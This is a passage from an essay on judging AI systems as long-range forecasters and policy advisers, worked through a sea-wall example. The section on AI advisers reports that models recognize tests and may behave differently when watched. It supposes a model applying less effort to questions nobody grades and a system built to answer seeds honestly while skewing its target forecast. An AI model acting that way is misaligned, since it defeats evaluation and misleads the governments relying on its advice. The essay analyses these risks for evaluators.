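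A bad forecast from talkie would therefore be little evidence against a frontier model. A good one would be more interesting, because it would show that even a weak model can infer something about 1955 from text written by 1930. The analyst would first have to rule out leakage and check that a simple trend line does worse.

General patterns may carry over to frontier models better than individual scores do. If models of several sizes all gave ranges that missed the true value twice as often after 25 years as after five, an analyst would have some reason to widen a frontier model's range for 2050. Knowing whether the pattern weakened as the models grew would help further. But the supply of old text is limited, so researchers may never be able to train a model on old text alone that approaches the frontier. Any conclusion about today's best systems would require extrapolating far beyond the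 models tested.

### Comparing the checks

Intermediate questions seem the most useful of the four for a panel of AI models, because events resolve them and the models' shared beliefs cannot affect the outcome. Coherence tests require far fewer resources, so it makes sense to run them first.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it can reveal | How a wrong forecaster can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
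| Intermediate questions | Conditional probabilities for events due in one to five years | An updated forecast and a short-range score | Which view of the future fits early events better | It predicts the event well but misjudges what the event means for 2100 |
| Coherence | Answers to related questions | A list of contradictions | Careless or confused probabilities | It applies the formula to the wrong yearly risk |
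| Reciprocal scoring | Predictions of another team's median | A score within days | Outliers and lack of effort | It shares the other team's error |
| Old-text backtest | Forecasts from a model with an early cutoff | Scores over decades | How accuracy changes with the horizon | Later text leaked into the model, or the result does not apply to newer models |

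## Deciding how far to rely on AI policy advice

Suppose an AI system has scored well on the seed questions and passed the other checks that are possible before 2100. A coastal government asks it whether to build a sea wall, and the system recommends building one. The argument for giving that recommendation extra weight has several steps:

1. The system scored well on the seed questions.
2. The score came from skill and not from luck or leaked answers.
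3. The same skill makes its forecasts for the target date more accurate.
4. The system applies that skill as fully to the target question as it did to the seeds.
5. It can forecast what would happen under each policy, including those the government rejects.
6. Its recommendation values the possible outcomes as the government or the public would.
7. Its advice on this policy should therefore carry more weight.

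An analyst can observe an AI system's score on seed questions directly, and can use clean seeds and held-out tests to show that luck and leakage are unlikely to explain it. There is little evidence that forecasting skill carries over across decades, and it comes from human forecasters. The seed score provides almost no evidence about the system's effort on questions that nobody will grade, its understanding of what policies do, or its values.

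Doubts about the separate steps compound. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise from the second to the sixth, given the ones before it, should be only 33% sure (0.8⁵) that all five hold. If one of them fails, the advice may still be good, but the seed score no longer supports it. A government can also accept only part of the argument, for example by relying on the system's forecast of sea level but leaving the decision about the wall to its own officials.

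### From a forecast to advice

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests one reason decision-makers have made little use of forecasts. Decision-makers who learn that an event has a 20% chance of happening still don't know whether a particular action would change that chance. To advise on whether to build a sea wall, a system has to forecast the damage with and without it.

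Even a perfectly calibrated pair of conditional forecasts can mislead. Suppose fast and slow ice loss are equally likely. With fast loss, the chance of a serious flood is 60% without a wall and 30% with one. With slow loss, it is 10% and 5%. The government will learn more about the ice before it decides, and it will build in 80% of the futures with fast loss and 20% of those with slow loss. The chance of a flood if the government builds is then

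0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%,

and the chance if it does not is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.

These forecasts are correct, but they make the wall look harmful when it halves the risk. Walls are associated with more floods because governments tend to build them where they expect floods. The analyst should instead ask what would happen if the government committed today to building or not building the wall, before learning anything more. The forecasts would then be 17.5% with the wall and 35% without it.

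Scoring such forecasts is also difficult, because once the wall exists, nobody can observe the same coast without it. The nearest substitutes for seed questions come from randomized trials, where an untreated group shows roughly what would have happened otherwise. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models without web access the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, then compared the models' forecasts with results that first appeared after the models' training cutoffs.

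On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a rule that predicts the average effect from the other papers. On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, these errors would be 0.8 and 1.2 points. The models' 80% ranges contained the results about 80% of the time, and the ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

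This is good evidence that models can predict something about what interventions do, and an analyst could use similar questions as seeds. But 37 of the 39 papers in Vivalt's initial sample used random assignment, which prevents the problem in the sea-wall example. The trials also had to produce results within a few years, so they could not show effects that take decades, such as a sea wall encouraging people to build houses behind it.

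When there is no trial, the analyst has to estimate what would have happened without the policy. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tests forecasts of how five policy changes affected the crowdsourced fact-checking program on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The researchers used a statistical model, fitted to data from before each change, to estimate what activity would have been without it. They then labeled the actual result an increase, a decrease or stable, counting anything within 20% of the estimate as stable. This produced 40 questions. A forecaster's score on them depends partly on whether the statistical model was right. The questions also cover only five policy changes, over overlapping periods, so they are far from independent.

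A forecaster may correctly predict the direction of a policy's effect but misjudge its size. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments for *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. The simulated participants responded in the same direction as people, but Zhu and colleagues warn that such simulations can misjudge the size of an effect. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) cites earlier work in which models may have exaggerated effects. Errors in size matter whenever a policy is only just worth its cost. If there is a 25% chance of damage, a wall that costs 20 is worth building if it would prevent a loss of 100, because the expected saving is 25. If the wall would really prevent a loss of only 70, the expected saving is 17.5 and the government should not build it.

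Forecasts can also change what they predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A forecast of flood damage can instead turn out wrong because a government responds by building a wall that prevents the damage. Forecasters should therefore state what response to each forecast they are assuming.

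Policy advice also depends on how much a government values future outcomes. If damage in 2100 would cost 100, a government that discounts the future by 1% a year would count it as a loss of 48 today, while one that discounts by 3% would count it as 11. The second government would refuse to spend 20 on a wall to prevent the damage, even if it were certain the damage would otherwise occur. Both governments could accept the same forecast, and seed questions can't show which one gives the right weight to people in 2100.

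### What is different about AI advisers

Developers can train a model to forecast by rewarding it for accuracy on questions with known answers. For recent models, those questions mostly resolve within months, so training gives no direct feedback on forecasts for 2100 and may leave serious long-range errors uncorrected.

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a model always gives it a probability of zero. On a three-month question, the true probability is about 0.25%, and the mistake raises the model's expected Brier score by only 0.000006. The probability that the disaster happens by 2100 is 52%, and on that question the same mistake raises the expected score by 0.28. Training on three-month questions would therefore do little to correct an error that makes the long-range forecast useless. Professional forecasters also get most of their feedback from short-range questions,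 but they have not usually been adjusted thousands of times to score better on them.

A model may also be able to tell a test question from one that nobody will ever grade. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. Of the 746 records, 413 came from tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

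OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety document from November 2026, lists more signs that the model recognized when it was being tested than it does for GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested GPT-6 Astra for misbehavior. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that because of this awareness, low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment.

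The problem is less severe for seed scores. Recognizing a test can lead a model to behave well, but it can't supply an unpublished glacier measurement, so a high score on clean seeds does show ability. The model may still not use that ability on the target question. This wouldn't require deception, since training may have taught it to research more carefully when a question looks likely to be scored. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured whether models can recognize tests, not whether they act differently as a result, and their tests were not about forecasting.

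An analyst can look for signs of this by comparing seeds and targets on how many searches the model runs, how long it reasons and how much its answers vary between runs. Even if all the questions have the same format, the model can recognize a target from a date of 2100. Seeds like the unpublished glacier measurements may be the hardest to tell apart from targets, because a question about 1950 to 2020 with no answer online also looks like one that nobody will grade.

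Developers and users may also have a stake in the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes two cases from AI testing. OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which the mathematicians who contributed to it did not know. The version of a model that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. An analyst who uses seed scores should therefore keep the answers hidden from developers and check that the system giving advice is the one that was scored.

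A scoring rule that rewards honesty on the seed questions does not remove a conflict of interest, because nobody will score the target forecast for decades. A developer that would profit from the wall could build a system that answers every seed question honestly and skews only the target forecast.

Users can bias the advice without changing the system. Suppose a system's answers to the same question average 15%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. An official who wants the wall could ask ten times and report only the highest answer, which would be about 23% on average. Keeping a record of every run would prevent this.

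### The reply that people are no better

Human experts share several of these faults. They get no feedback on their forecasts for 2100 either, they know when someone is testing them, and some work for organizations with a stake in the result. The alternative to AI advice is often the opinion of an expert whose forecasts nobody has scored.

Human experts often score poorly. In the Great Barrier Reef study, Hemming and colleagues found that only 23 of the 58 participants had calibration scores above 0.05. Some individuals did better than their group's combined forecast, but years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings did not predict which ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed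 predictions.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would reject AI forecasts but rely on a distinguished professor. Vivalt makes a similar point about policy effects. Trials may remain the best evidence, but where none exists, an AI forecast is useful if it is better than a human one.

But the reply supports comparing the AI system with a human adviser, not assuming that the system would do better. The fairest comparison would give both the same seed questions and keep the answers from both. This would still test only their forecasts. A minister can question a human adviser about their values and dismiss the adviser for dishonest advice, but it is less clear who is accountable for an AI system's recommendation. One system may also advise many governments at once, so they could all make the same mistake.

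### When the weights decide whether to build

Suppose two AI systems estimate the chance of a damaging rise in sea level, the first at 10% and the second at 40%. Protection costs 20 and would prevent a loss of 100, both discounted to today's money. The expected saving is 100 times the probability of damage, so protection is worth its cost if that probability is above 20%.

With equal weights, the combined probability is 25% and the government should build. If the first system has 80% of the weight, the combined probability is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, and it should not. The choice changes where

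10w + 40(1 − w) = 20,

which gives a weight *w* of two-thirds for the first system. The government therefore needs to know whether the seed evidence justifies giving the first system more than twice the weight of the second.

The Classical Model's formula can easily give one system two-thirds of the weight, but it takes strong evidence to justify that much. If the two systems were equally informative, the first would get more than two-thirds if its calibration score was more than double the second's. If two perfectly calibrated systems answered separate sets of seed questions, their scores would differ by at least a factor of two about half the time. In about a quarter of cases, chance alone would give the first system enough weight to stop the wall.

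The government must also consider that an advantage on the seeds may not last until 2100. Suppose that, based on the seeds, the first system should get a weight of 80% if its advantage lasts and 50% if it does not. Its overall weight is then above two-thirds only if the advantage has more than a 56% chance of lasting. Even if the first system should get all the weight when its advantage lasts, that chance would have to be above a third. In the earlier example, the conditions behind a good seed score had a 2% chance of ending each year, which gave them a 22% chance of lasting until 2100. With the 80% and 50% weights, the combined probability would then be 23%, so the government should build. If the yearly chance of ending were 0.5%, the combined probability would be 19% and it should not.

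A system with a large weight can also influence the decision more easily. With 80% of the weight, the first system could reverse the decision by forecasting just over 15% instead of 10%, and no seed question would reveal the change.

Policymakers may be able to avoid the dispute about weights by considering other policies. Suppose a lower wall costs 8 and reduces the loss from 100 to 40. The table shows each policy's expected total cost, including any damage it does not prevent.

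| Policy | 10% chance of damage | 16% | 25% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10 | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Lower wall | 12 | 14.4 | 18 | 24 |
| Full protection | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The lower wall is the cheapest policy at both 16% and 25%, so the government no longer has to choose between those two sets of weights. It is the cheapest whenever the first system's weight is between one-third and 89%. Even if one system is exactly right, the lower wall costs at most 4 more than the cheapest policy.

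Real projects will not always offer such a compromise, since half a dam may be worse than none. Choosing a policy that does well under every forecast also gives extreme forecasters a lot of influence. Suppose the government measures how far each policy falls short of the best one under each forecast, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. With forecasts of 10% and 40%, the largest shortfalls are 4 for the lower wall, 10 for full protection and 20 for no protection. If a third system forecasts certain damage, the lower wall's largest shortfall rises to 28 (it costs 48, against 20 for full protection), so the government picks full protection instead.

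*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the related objection that planning for the worst case can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. The government should therefore screen out forecasters with clearly bad records before looking for a policy that suits all the rest.

### A procedure for an adviser

For a target decades away, an adviser could combine these methods in the following order:

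1. Before seeing any scores, list the policies, ask the responsible officials what each outcome is worth, and calculate the probabilities at which the best policy changes.
2. Use the seeds to screen out forecasters that clearly fail. Reasonable grounds are a calibration score below 0.05 after correcting for related seeds, or doing no better than a simple rule such as predicting no change.
3. Give the remaining forecasters equal weights, after averaging those that share an underlying model. If there are no relevant seeds, do this without screening.
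4. Use performance weights instead only if there are enough clean and independent seeds, they closely resemble the target, and the weights beat equal weights on held-out questions. For a distant target, also require some evidence that the advantage lasts.
5. If the best policy still depends on weights that the evidence cannot settle, look for one that does well under all the remaining forecasts, and decide what new evidence would reopen the question.

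The best default for questions about a date like 2100 seems to be screening out the bad AI forecasters and weighting the rest equally. Seed scores are usually enough to identify bad forecasters but seldom enough to rank the good ones, as with the Metaculus bots.

Performance weights are easier to justify for forecasts only a year or two ahead. Hemming and colleagues leave decision-makers to judge whether the weights are worth the effort. Two studies of invasive species in the Great Lakes justified the effort by citing the value of the fisheries and the risk of lawsuits over mismanagement. When there aren't enough resources for seed questions, Hemming and colleagues still prefer an equally weighted group to one expert with good credentials.

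The adviser should disclose enough for someone else to repeat the work, naming each model, version, prompt and search tool and reporting every run, including those that gave unwelcome answers. The adviser should also publish the seed scores with the effective number of seeds, and state who paid for the work and who decided what the outcomes were worth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* includes the simplest kind of disclosure, a note that three named language models did most of the drafting while human researchers directed them and checked the facts.

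An adviser that published everything could not reuse its seed questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends independent evaluation and tiered disclosure for AI risk models. An adviser could likewise publish the scores and weights but show the questions only to an independent auditor. The paper also points out that the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modeling, although nobody has agreed on what that is. An adviser therefore cannot just cite a standard method and has to explain each choice.

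The most useful numbers to publish are the result under equal weights and the weight at which the recommended policy changes. In the example with only two policies, these are 25% and two-thirds. A reader who distrusts the seed questions can then see that the case against building depends on those questions.
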